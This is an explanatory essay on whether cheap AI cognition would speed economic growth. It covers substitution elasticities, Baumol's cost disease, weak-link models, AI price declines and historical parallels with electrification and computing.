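# When thinking becomes cheap: what would then limit the pace of economic change

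## The question and the economic terms it needs

Cheap cognition is mental work (analysis, design, writing, coding, planning) that AI systems supply at a small fraction of what a person would cost. Economists disagree about what an abundance of it would do. Some think the main limit on progress is the supply of knowledge work, meaning work that produces information or decisions and that someone could do from a computer. In that case, automating knowledge work, especially research, would make technology advance and economies grow several times faster. Others think experiments, construction, regulation and coordination would soon become the main limits, so even unlimited cheap cognition would bring only modest gains.

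Suppose an AI system designs a promising drug molecule in an afternoon, where a team of chemists would have needed a year. Somebody still has to make the molecule, test it in cells and animals, recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether they get better. Then a regulator has to read the results and a factory has to produce the drug to a constant standard. If design took one year of a ten-year process, making it instant would still leave nine years. Matt Clancy, an economist, lists such delays in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on computing and economics: diseases take time to progress, and a drug company must run clinical trials before it can sell a drug. A power plant designed just as quickly would still need planning permission and an environmental assessment.

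Those nine years are the project's latency, the time from start to finish. Throughput, the number of projects that finish in a year, can rise even if latency stays the same. Given a hundred good molecules instead of one, and the resources to run the trials side by side, more drugs would reach patients every year even though each still took nine years. There may not be enough hospitals, trial participants and money to do this.

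People often confuse two questions. The first is how much richer an economy becomes when AI takes over the knowledge work that people already do. The drug company saves its chemists' salaries, the chemists find other work, and total output rises to a higher level, then grows at the old rate. The second is whether new drugs, materials and machines then arrive faster year after year, which would raise the growth rate. One can consistently expect a large gain in the level and none in the growth rate.

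The difference matters more as time passes. A single 25% step equals about eleven years of growth at 2%, roughly the American rate per person over the twentieth century. An economy that gets no step but grows at 4% instead of 2% overtakes the stepped-up economy after eleven and a half years and keeps pulling away. Besiroglu uses "explosive growth" to mean something much faster, at least ten times the annual rate of the past century for a decade or more. Clancy calculates that ten years of growth at 20% would equal about ninety years at 2%.

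### Designs and building crews

A hypothetical firm of 100 people, all on the same wage, builds small power plants. Twenty are designers and eighty work in ten crews of eight. Each plant needs one design and one crew for a year, and the designers produce ten designs a year, so the firm builds ten plants a year. If an AI system then supplies hundreds of designs at almost no cost, the firm still builds ten plants a year because it still has ten crews, and the extra designs go unused. The crews are the binding constraint, meaning the input that would raise output if the firm had more of it. Relaxing a constraint that does not bind does not raise output.

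The firm does gain something, though. If its twenty designers can learn to build, they make up two and a half more crews, and the firm averages twelve and a half plants a year, a one-time rise of 25%. Clancy makes the same point about invention, using a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, the whole job takes half as long. The size of the firm's gain depends on the cost share of design, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Design took 20% of the wage bill, so with free design, work that used to cost the firm 100 costs 80.

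Economists would also record a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and the usual measure of technological progress. Ignoring machinery, the firm went from 10 plants per hundred workers to 12.5. If it had instead reached 12.5 plants by hiring 25 more people in the old proportions, output would have risen just as much but TFP would not have changed.

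In this firm, designs and crews are complements because each is of little use without the other. AI designs and human designs are substitutes, since more of one makes up for less of the other. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between. For example, extra design effort might allow a plant to arrive as factory-made modules, replacing some of the building labour on site. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces another. If designs become 1% cheaper relative to crews, a firm that minimises its costs will use σ% more designs per crew.

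The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

$$Y = A\left[\,s\,D^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-s)\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where Y is output, D is designs and C is crews, each measured as a multiple of its starting amount. The letter s stands for the cost share of design at the start, and A for TFP. When σ approaches 0, output follows whichever input is scarcer, as in the firm above. At exactly σ = 1 the exponents break down, and the formula's limit is Y = A·Dˢ·C¹⁻ˢ. The table keeps the crews fixed, sets s at 0.2, and shows output as a multiple of where it began.

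| σ | Ten times the designs | A thousand times the designs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 50.8 |

When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, because no quantity of designs can make up for the missing crews. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.25, which matches the gain from retraining the designers only by coincidence. When σ is 1 or higher there is no ceiling, so much of the argument about AI and growth is about σ.

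Cost shares also change. Suppose each input is paid what its last unit adds to output. If design starts at 20% of spending and the number of designs rises tenfold, design's share falls to about 2% when σ = 0.5 and rises to 44% when σ = 2. An activity can therefore become far more productive while its share of spending shrinks to almost nothing. Clancy expects this in sectors that AI automates completely, unless people want much more of what those sectors make.

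### What AI work costs at the end of 2026

Developers who use AI models pay by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. A million tokens would fill several long novels. In September 2026, the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both had list prices of $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it writes, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November with both prices 20% lower, which works out to $8 and $40.

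The price of matching an older AI model's ability has fallen sharply. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024.

The most careful recent estimate of token prices shows a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined about 21,000 posted prices with a capability score estimated from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Tracking each model's own price from month to month gives a fall of only 7% a year, because sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. But new models tend to launch at about the price of the weaker ones they surpass. After adjusting for this, Zhu estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between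 January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though individual bargains still appeared. The newsletter Latent Space relayed an observation that OpenAI's small Luna model had matched the March flagship's score on a composite index at about one-thirteenth of the token price, with the warning that developers to some extent train their models for such tests.

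The price per token can mislead, because a model that uses more tokens to reach an answer can cost less per token but more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the cost of running whole benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, then looks at the models that gave the best performance for the money. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, though the programming estimate rests on only 21 data points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which tracked the price of tokens but not how many each model used, found declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

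How fast the cost falls depends heavily on how demanding the level of performance is. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The lower figure is a decline of about 41% a year, close to Zhu's rate for tokens, so part of the apparent conflict may come from comparing different levels of performance.

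Luke Emberson and David Roodman of the research institute Epoch AI report a decline that is a little faster still. In "The Plunging Price of Thought", they estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the same study, reports that reaching one score on the science test cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and, less than eighteen months later, 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. The estimate assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest adequate model, which few do. The study also shares two of its five benchmarks with Gundlach and colleagues, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate benchmarks.

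Zhu tried to build a price index per completed task but could not determine whether the price had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the paper's first version. The index therefore neither supports nor refutes Epoch's thirteenfold decline.

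Users can still end up spending more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models of the day rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Users also give AI larger jobs. An AI agent working through a programming task repeatedly reads the same material, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that it uses, on average, 3,500 times as many tokens as a single reasoning question. A developer who used to ask for one function and now hands over a whole bug may pay more per job even as each token gets cheaper. The best models can also get cheaper to run, if OpenAI's figures are right. IBTimes UK reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Even so, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent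 Model Releases on GDPx*, judge that many tasks cannot justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI tried leading models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two scored 65% on average. In November, Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

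### The two positions

Those who expect a great acceleration start from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea without using it up. More workers find more ideas, which make everyone more productive, and the larger economy can support still more workers. This loop has been slow because human populations grow by a few per cent a year at most. AI workers run on chips, so investment can multiply them far faster. Besiroglu makes this case for systems that can do most or all of the tasks people do, which is more than cheap knowledge work alone. He accepts that there are bottlenecks but thinks output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if AI remained unable to do a quarter of all tasks, and that high prices at the remaining bottlenecks would draw investment towards removing them. Slow tests could also speed up, since engineers could launch many rocket designs at once, plan experiments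 better and replace some experiments with simulations. At the start of the debate, he gave explosive growth a 65% chance if such AI arrives. By the end, he called anything between 25% and 75% reasonable.

Those who expect modest gains stress that many different things have to happen before an invention changes anything. Clancy points out that machines have been taking over tasks for a century, including the mental work of human computers. Displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, the reward for automating those tasks kept rising, and American growth stayed near 2%. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than one decisive obstacle. These vary by industry and include a scarce material, a job nobody has written down in a form a machine could learn from, a licence, a growing season and an audience that wants a human performer. He thinks AI will probably raise growth, and puts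 the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is more open to an acceleration, which he calls distinctly possible. He expects large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of weak links, the essential tasks that hold down total output because they have not improved along with the rest.

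## Why output can stay limited when thinking costs almost nothing

The case for modest gains fits into a short argument.

1. Producing almost anything takes many different tasks.
2. The tasks are complements.
3. AI makes some of the tasks abundant and leaves the rest roughly as they were.
4. So output cannot rise above what the unimproved tasks allow.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the speed of a complicated process depends on the part that is most fragile or hardest to replace. Some parts of a car might survive 300 miles an hour, but the car cannot go that fast unless all of them do. Economists often illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development around the example in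 1993. The same principle applies to thinking. Jones observes that a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

If σ is below 1, the conclusion follows because output always has a ceiling. But the forecast depends heavily on whether that ceiling is 1% above today's output or twenty times today's output, so the argument needs a numerical estimate of the ceiling.

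### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described the same problem between industries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size.

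Suppose half the workers write essays, half construct buildings, and people want essays and buildings in fixed proportions. If writing becomes a hundred times faster, nearly all the writers can move to construction, and the economy makes 1.98 times as much of both. A second hundredfold speed-up adds only 1%, because only about one worker in a hundred is still writing and could move to construction.

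The "disease" is that buildings become expensive compared with essays. Builders put up no more buildings per day than before, but their employers have to pay them more because wages have risen elsewhere and builders could leave. The Gradient essay cites Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, who use this to explain why televisions and food became cheap while health care and education took a growing share of people's incomes. As spending shifts towards the slow industry, the whole economy's growth rate moves closer to that industry's. The essay also cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in American data that uneven innovation had slowed overall productivity growth.

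### How high the ceiling is

The production function for designs and building crews gives the height of the ceiling. Let D now stand for all the tasks that AI takes over and C for all the others. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term containing D shrinks towards zero as D grows without limit. With the other tasks still at their starting level of 1, what remains is

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = (1-s)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

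where s is the cost share of AI's tasks before the change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive this result for tasks that machines come to perform with infinite productivity. When s is small, the gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5, then, making something free adds about as much to output as people now spend on it.

The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

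| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| A larger share (s = 60%) | 1.48 | 2.50 | 15.6 |

Jones and Tonetti calculate the first two cases. They base the share for software on the size of the American publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers at banks and carmakers, so the true share of software work is probably higher. For cognitive labour, they start from the two-thirds of GDP that goes to workers and assume that AI could do half of that work. They report a gain of 18% for cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, though the formula gives 19%.

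Cognition's assumed share of GDP matters as much as σ. At σ = 0.5, raising the share from a third to 60% increases the output gain from 50% to 150%. With the share at a third, σ would have to be about 0.69 to produce the same gain. A share of 60% is high but not absurd. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites an estimate that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic, but those workers do not receive 60% of GDP. If they earned the average wage, their share would be about 40%, and free cognition would raise output by two-thirds at σ = 0.5.

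Besiroglu's claim that output could rise ten- or a hundredfold, even if AI can't do a quarter of tasks, also depends on σ. If those tasks make up a quarter of costs, a tenfold rise requires a σ of about 0.62 and a hundredfold rise about 0.77. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by only 81%. Two people could therefore agree on which tasks AI can do and still disagree enormously about how much output would rise, because they assume different values of σ.

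The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks at its present level, as if the analysts and programmers whom AI replaced did nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, that work, another third of GDP, would have twice the labour. The third that goes to machinery and buildings would stay the same. The gain from free cognitive labour would then rise from 19% to 48% at σ = 0.3, and from 50% to 100% at σ = 0.5. Retraining on that scale would be slow and incomplete, so the true gain is presumably between these figures.

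Spread over ten years, a 19% gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the usual American rate. A 50% gain would add about 4.1 points a year. In both cases, growth would fall back after that.

### Why spending on an abundant input shrinks

Baumol's logic has a counterpart in what people pay for each input. In the earlier example, design's share of spending fell as designs multiplied if σ was below 1, and rose if it was above 1. The reason lies in the definition of σ. Suppose the price of thinking falls by a factor of k relative to everything else a firm buys. The firm will then use k^σ times as much thinking per unit of the other inputs. It pays 1/k as much for each unit, so its spending on thinking, relative to its other spending, changes by a factor of

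$$\frac{k^{\sigma}}{k} = k^{\sigma-1}$$

This factor is less than 1 whenever σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and the price of thinking falls a hundredfold, thinking's share of the firm's costs falls from a third to about 5%.

Jones and Tonetti see this pattern in computers, whose share of American business income has fallen since 2000 as computing power multiplied. But the rule applies to a fixed set of tasks. If cheap machines also take over tasks that people used to do, spending on machines can rise. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automating new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect when tasks are complements, and capital's share of income grows. The American figures in Jones and Tonetti are consistent with this, as capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. AI's share of spending could therefore rise for years while AI takes over more tasks,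 then fall once few are left.

### A physical sector and an intelligence sector

Kording, an AI researcher, and Marinescu, an economist, wanted to turn their fields' disagreement into one about measurable numbers. They divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work people could do remotely, where AI can easily replace them. The physical sector covers work that requires presence, including highly cognitive work such as surgery and courtroom advocacy, where people are harder to replace with machines. Workers move freely between the two. The elasticity of substitution between the sectors, σ, is set at 0.6, which makes them complements.

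Kording and Marinescu call the result intelligence saturation. An excavator can move only so much earth in an hour. Better planning means fewer wasted trips, but once none are wasted, further planning adds nothing. Schooling is another of their examples. AI might write much better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to use them with a class, and American school districts that taught online during the pandemic did significantly worse.

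Some of Kording and Marinescu's other evidence is weaker. They note that cognitive ability dips slightly among the very highest earners, and that two future Nobel laureates failed to qualify for a famous study of gifted children because their IQs were too low. We can't infer much from differences between individuals about what a laboratory could do with a thousand times as much analysis. They also cite surveys in which people who used AI chatbots saved around 3% to 5% of their working time. The surveys cover early chatbots, which many firms had barely begun to use, so slow adoption explains the small savings just as well as saturation does.

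More surprisingly, wages in the baseline of Kording and Marinescu's model first rise and then fall as AI takes over a growing share of the intelligence tasks, with the amounts of AI and physical equipment held fixed. More output from the intelligence sector makes physical work more valuable, which raises wages. But displaced workers also move into physical jobs, leaving less equipment for each worker, which lowers wages. The first effect is larger initially, and the second is larger later.

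This rise and fall in wages is a possibility rather than a forecast. Kording and Marinescu could not find good estimates for two of the model's weights, the importance of the physical sector in total output and the importance of equipment within that sector. They set both "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". When they raise the first weight from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise throughout. The fall also depends on a fixed supply of AI. In another simulation, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while the stock of AI doubles every six months, and wages rise and then level off. If the stock doubles only every two years, wages rise more slowly but still do not fall.

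Kording and Marinescu had to combine the slower doubling with a σ of 1.33 to make wages fall while AI grows. In that case, wages drop before AI has taken over the last intelligence tasks, then grow without limit. A higher σ is therefore good for output but can be bad for workers during the transition. If online lessons and remote consultations can easily replace classrooms and clinics, physical jobs offer displaced workers less protection. With twice as much physical capital, wages rise faster and reach a higher peak.

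In the baseline, wages can fall only while the share of workers in physical jobs is rising, and statisticians can track that share.

### Where the estimates of σ come from

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that no one has directly measured σ between physical and intelligence work. They use 0.6, the middle of a range that Oberfield and Raval estimated for capital and labour in American manufacturing, because they reason that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one. The resemblance is loose, since a welder's physical work counts as labour and a data centre used for intelligence work counts as capital.

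Jones and Tonetti draw on the same literature and choose 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They cite a survey of many studies in which Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3, Young's estimates of 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7. These all measure substitution between capital and labour, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper bound on substitution between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. The published estimates combine both responses, while σ covers only the first.

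That is a good reason to go below the published numbers, but it doesn't determine how far below to go. Jones and Tonetti also try 0.1 and 0.5 in their work on past automation. If cognitive labour makes up a third of GDP and becomes free, output would rise by 5% at σ = 0.1, 50% at σ = 0.5, and 84% at Kording and Marinescu's 0.6.

The assumed σ has also changed between versions of the paper. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes an earlier version that used σ = 0.5 in the cognitive-labour example and reported a 50% gain. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones was using 0.2 by July, which would reduce the gain to 11%. This doesn't make the weak-link argument wrong, but it is a reason not to cite any one of these percentages as a finding.

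The elasticity between capital and labour would probably be higher if firms had years to redesign what they do, because handing new tasks to machines takes time. Martinez (2019), in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares*, derives that elasticity from how automation is spread across firms, so it can change as the technology spreads. Redesign can also help without changing σ. Demirer models production as a fixed sequence of steps but lets firms choose how to group them into tasks and jobs. A firm can then save money by giving AI a whole run of neighbouring steps, though every step is still necessary.

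A very large increase in cheap thinking may have the opposite effect. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* argues that only some stages of a supply chain can make good use of extra remote work. As remote work becomes abundant, the other stages come to matter most, and the economy behaves as if σ had fallen. Estimates from modest price changes would then overstate the gain from a huge one. None of these works measures whether this effect is larger than the rise in σ that time may bring.

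### Whether the list of weak links stays fixed

The formula holds fixed the list of tasks that AI can do. Jones and Tonetti's account of history suggests that extending the list matters most. They estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. This is because better machines help less and less when they are confined to the same tasks.

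This estimate relies on ChatGPT's research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. If automation proceeded at half the speed ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, leaving little of the result certain. They call the numbers preliminary, and their January 2026 draft had put the loss at essentially all TFP growth.

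If the list of automated tasks keeps growing, the ceiling on output rises steeply as the list nears completion. With 95% of costs automated, output could reach 3.6 times its starting level if σ = 0.3, and 20 times if σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some of the work for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. They simulate the gradual automation of the rest separately.

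Bayesian Investor disagrees about the timing. It predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer among the remaining weak links. The second prediction is right in an important respect, because investment can increase the number of robots much faster than the number of people. But Bayesian Investor also expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and σ would still determine how much an energy shortage limits output. Its date for capable robots assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks will extend to physical work, which the other side doubts.

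Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model a new idea improves every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The cost-share rule supports this objection. When cognitive labour accounts for a third of spending, a 1% improvement in everything else raises output by about 0.67%. Once cognition is free, the same improvement raises output by 1%, so the reward for working on the remaining tasks is 50% larger. Coey adds that people and machines often do a task together. AI might make an electrician faster without replacing her, which would strengthen a weak link that is purely human in the model. He concedes that such extensions to the model are much easier to suggest than to build.

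A fixed list of tasks might also leave out new goods. Jones and Tonetti deal with this by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. They made this choice partly because, in their formula, adding a new task can reduce output if every task is essential, which is not what happens when somebody invents a useful product. They also explored a version in which people value variety and new products can require new tasks. It was considerably more complicated and led to many of the same predictions, though they leave a full treatment to later work.

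New goods could still raise the limit on output if people came to prefer things made mostly with cheap thinking. A household that spends its evenings in virtual worlds may want fewer restaurant meals and flights. The tasks needed to provide a flight would still be complements, but the household would have substituted one product for another. Some new goods may also matter far more to people than their contribution to GDP would indicate. Conversable Economist gives the example of AI research that offers the average person several more decades of healthy life.

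### Estimates of the effect on growth

The formula describes what would happen if AI performed a set of tasks without limit. Forecasts for the next decade are usually narrower. They estimate the share of spending that goes to tasks AI will affect and the percentage it will save on them. Multiplying the two gives the rise in productivity, which hardly depends on σ when the savings are small. If tasks that make up 5% of costs become 15% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. If the share were 20% and the saving 35%, it would rise by 7%.

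Two well-known estimates from 2024 differ by about that much. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points, according to Jones and Tonetti's summary of both papers. Over ten years, TFP would gain at most 1% under the first estimate and about 7% under the second. Both estimates were made before AI agents could take on long programming jobs, so they are better evidence of how sensitive the method is to its assumptions than of what to expect now.

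The newest figure comes from the version of Jones's essay that the Journal of Economic Perspectives published in summer 2026. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, and cognitive labour made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. That result assumes σ is 0.2; if σ were 0.5, GDP would double. Jones offers the calculation as an illustration. Conversable Economist says the change will probably take a few decades, because land, natural resources, organisations and politics will also slow it. Spread over twenty years, a 19% gain would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, close to what Aghion and Bunel expected.

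## What happened when computing became cheap

Computing since 1970 is the closest precedent for a collapse in the price of a mental input. Clerks once did a bank's arithmetic, sorting and record-keeping by hand, and computers now do it for almost nothing. The cost of computation has halved about every two years, according to Kording and Marinescu, who draw on work by William Nordhaus. At that rate, it falls by a factor of roughly 100 million over 53 years. Jones says he carries 100 million times more transistors in his pocket than in the early 1970s.

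AI prices would take about seven years to fall that far at Epoch AI's estimated rate of thirteenfold a year, or 36 years at Zhu's rate of 40% a year.

### The growth record

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1880, and cheap computing did not change that trend. In the studies that Kording and Marinescu review, which cover the United States and other rich countries, information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth, even in the 1990s and 2000s, when its contribution was greatest.

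The cost-share rule gives about the same answer. On Jones's chart, IT's share of American value added stays between about 3% and 4.5% from 1985 onwards. A price that halves every two years falls by 29% a year. If the price of everything the IT industry sells had fallen that fast, the saving would have added 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. The price of programmers' work did not fall that fast, so the true figure should be somewhat lower.

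The small change in the share is harder to explain. Between 1985 and 2025 the price of computation fell about a millionfold. With a fixed set of uses and σ at 0.5, spending on computation relative to everything else would have fallen to a thousandth of its old level. It didn't, and that must be partly because people kept finding new uses for computers and partly because much of the industry's income comes from software and services.

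Computers may have made a difference to growth even though it stayed at 2%. Jones suggests that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. On this view, AI might be the next invention that keeps growth at 2% for a while longer.

The gains from IT also came in a burst. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis. John Fernald, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Where did the productivity slowdown come from?* (2014), traced the slowdown to industries that make IT or use it heavily. He interpreted it as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, output per hour grew by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.2%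 a year from then until 2021.

Economists have three main explanations for why such a large fall in price did so little to growth: weak links, uneven innovation and delay.

### Weak links

Jones favours the weak-links explanation. It fits a burst followed by a return to normal, because making a few tasks nearly free raises output only once. But it doesn't explain why the burst came in the 1990s, after computing had been getting cheaper for decades.

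Weak links imply that a further hundredfold fall in the price of AI tokens would matter much less than AI becoming able to do one more important task.

### Uneven innovation

Weak links limit what an economy can produce with the techniques it has. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, propose that uneven progress also slows the arrival of new techniques. In their main example, the car, the first Toyota Prius (1997) still relied mainly on a petrol engine because its nickel battery could only assist the engine. Making the car fully electric required a better battery, such as lithium-ion, however much engine software improved.

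To test the idea, Acemoglu and colleagues followed 462 American manufacturing industries over five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. For each industry they calculated the average TFP growth of its suppliers, M, giving more weight to suppliers on which the industry spent more. They also calculated V, the variance of the suppliers' growth around that average. They then estimated

$$\Delta \text{TFP} = \beta_M M + \beta_V V + \text{other factors}$$

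A negative β_V means an industry grows more slowly when its suppliers progress unevenly, even if their average progress is the same. The main estimate was −0.74, with a standard error of 0.12.

Suppose the suppliers of two industries become 10% more productive, on average, over five years. In one industry, every supplier improves by 10%. In the other, half improve by 20% and half don't improve at all, so V is 0.01. The estimate implies that the second industry's own productivity would grow about 0.7 percentage points less than the first's over that period. Acemoglu and colleagues report that doubling the variance is associated with about 0.9 points less growth, or a little under 0.2 points a year.

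That is a modest effect, but the variance of TFP growth across manufacturing roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, largely because TFP grew faster in computers and electronics than in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that manufacturing TFP growth in 1997–2007 would have been 6.5% instead of 3.3% if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level. They call these magnitudes "suggestive but far from definitive".

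A shock that hits an industry and its suppliers together could create a misleading correlation. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore predicted the American suppliers' growth from the growth of the same industries in France, Germany and Britain, and got similar estimates. In their 2023 draft, they also left out computers and electronics, and the relationship survived, though with a standard error almost five times as large. The totals are less stable than this relationship. The draft put actual manufacturing TFP growth in 1997–2007 at −1.6%, but the published version, which weights industries by sales instead of value added, puts it at 3.3%.

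Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, object more seriously that the dataset behind the result looks very different from other productivity data and does not show the well-known swings since the Second World War. When they repeated the analysis with better but less detailed data, uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. They conclude that the harm from imbalance is "an intriguing conjecture" but not proven. Less detailed data can hide an imbalance by merging fast and slow suppliers into one industry, so their result doesn't refute the original. But the effect changes sign depending on the dataset, so it is not a sound basis for a forecast.

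If the effect is real, AI's economic impact depends heavily on which industries it improves. Rapid progress in software alone would widen the imbalance and do less for industries that combine software with materials and machinery. Progress in a lagging industry would have an unusually large effect. Acemoglu and colleagues list pharmaceutical preparation and basic chemicals among the worst bottlenecks, so using AI to speed up progress in either would matter more than that industry's share of spending suggests.

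### Delay

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the electric motor. According to History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts running through several floors. At first, manufacturers often just added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that a factory could then occupy a single storey, with its machines in the order the work required. The building could be lighter because it no longer had to support overhead shafts, and a manager could alter one department without stopping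 the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) finds that getting more output from the same labour and capital mattered more than saving energy.

Few owners wanted to scrap a steam-era factory that still worked, and electricity from the grid did not become much cheaper until after 1914. Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. During that decade, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1%. David and Wright attribute only part of this growth to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages relative to other prices were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

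Computers seemed to follow the same path. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1999 David and Wright saw signs of faster growth to come, and the boom of those years partly confirmed this. But the IT boom ended within about a decade, whereas the surge of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The idea that productivity gains lag behind a new technology therefore explains the slow start better than it explains why the boom was so short.

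Delay can also distort productivity statistics. Suppose a firm moves ten of its hundred workers from serving customers to redesigning the business around a new computer system. Measured output per worker falls by about 10%, because the firm's accounts leave out the value of the redesign. When the new system later raises output, measured productivity jumps, though part of the gain is a return on the earlier work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) named this pattern after the shape of measured productivity over time, which dips and then rises.

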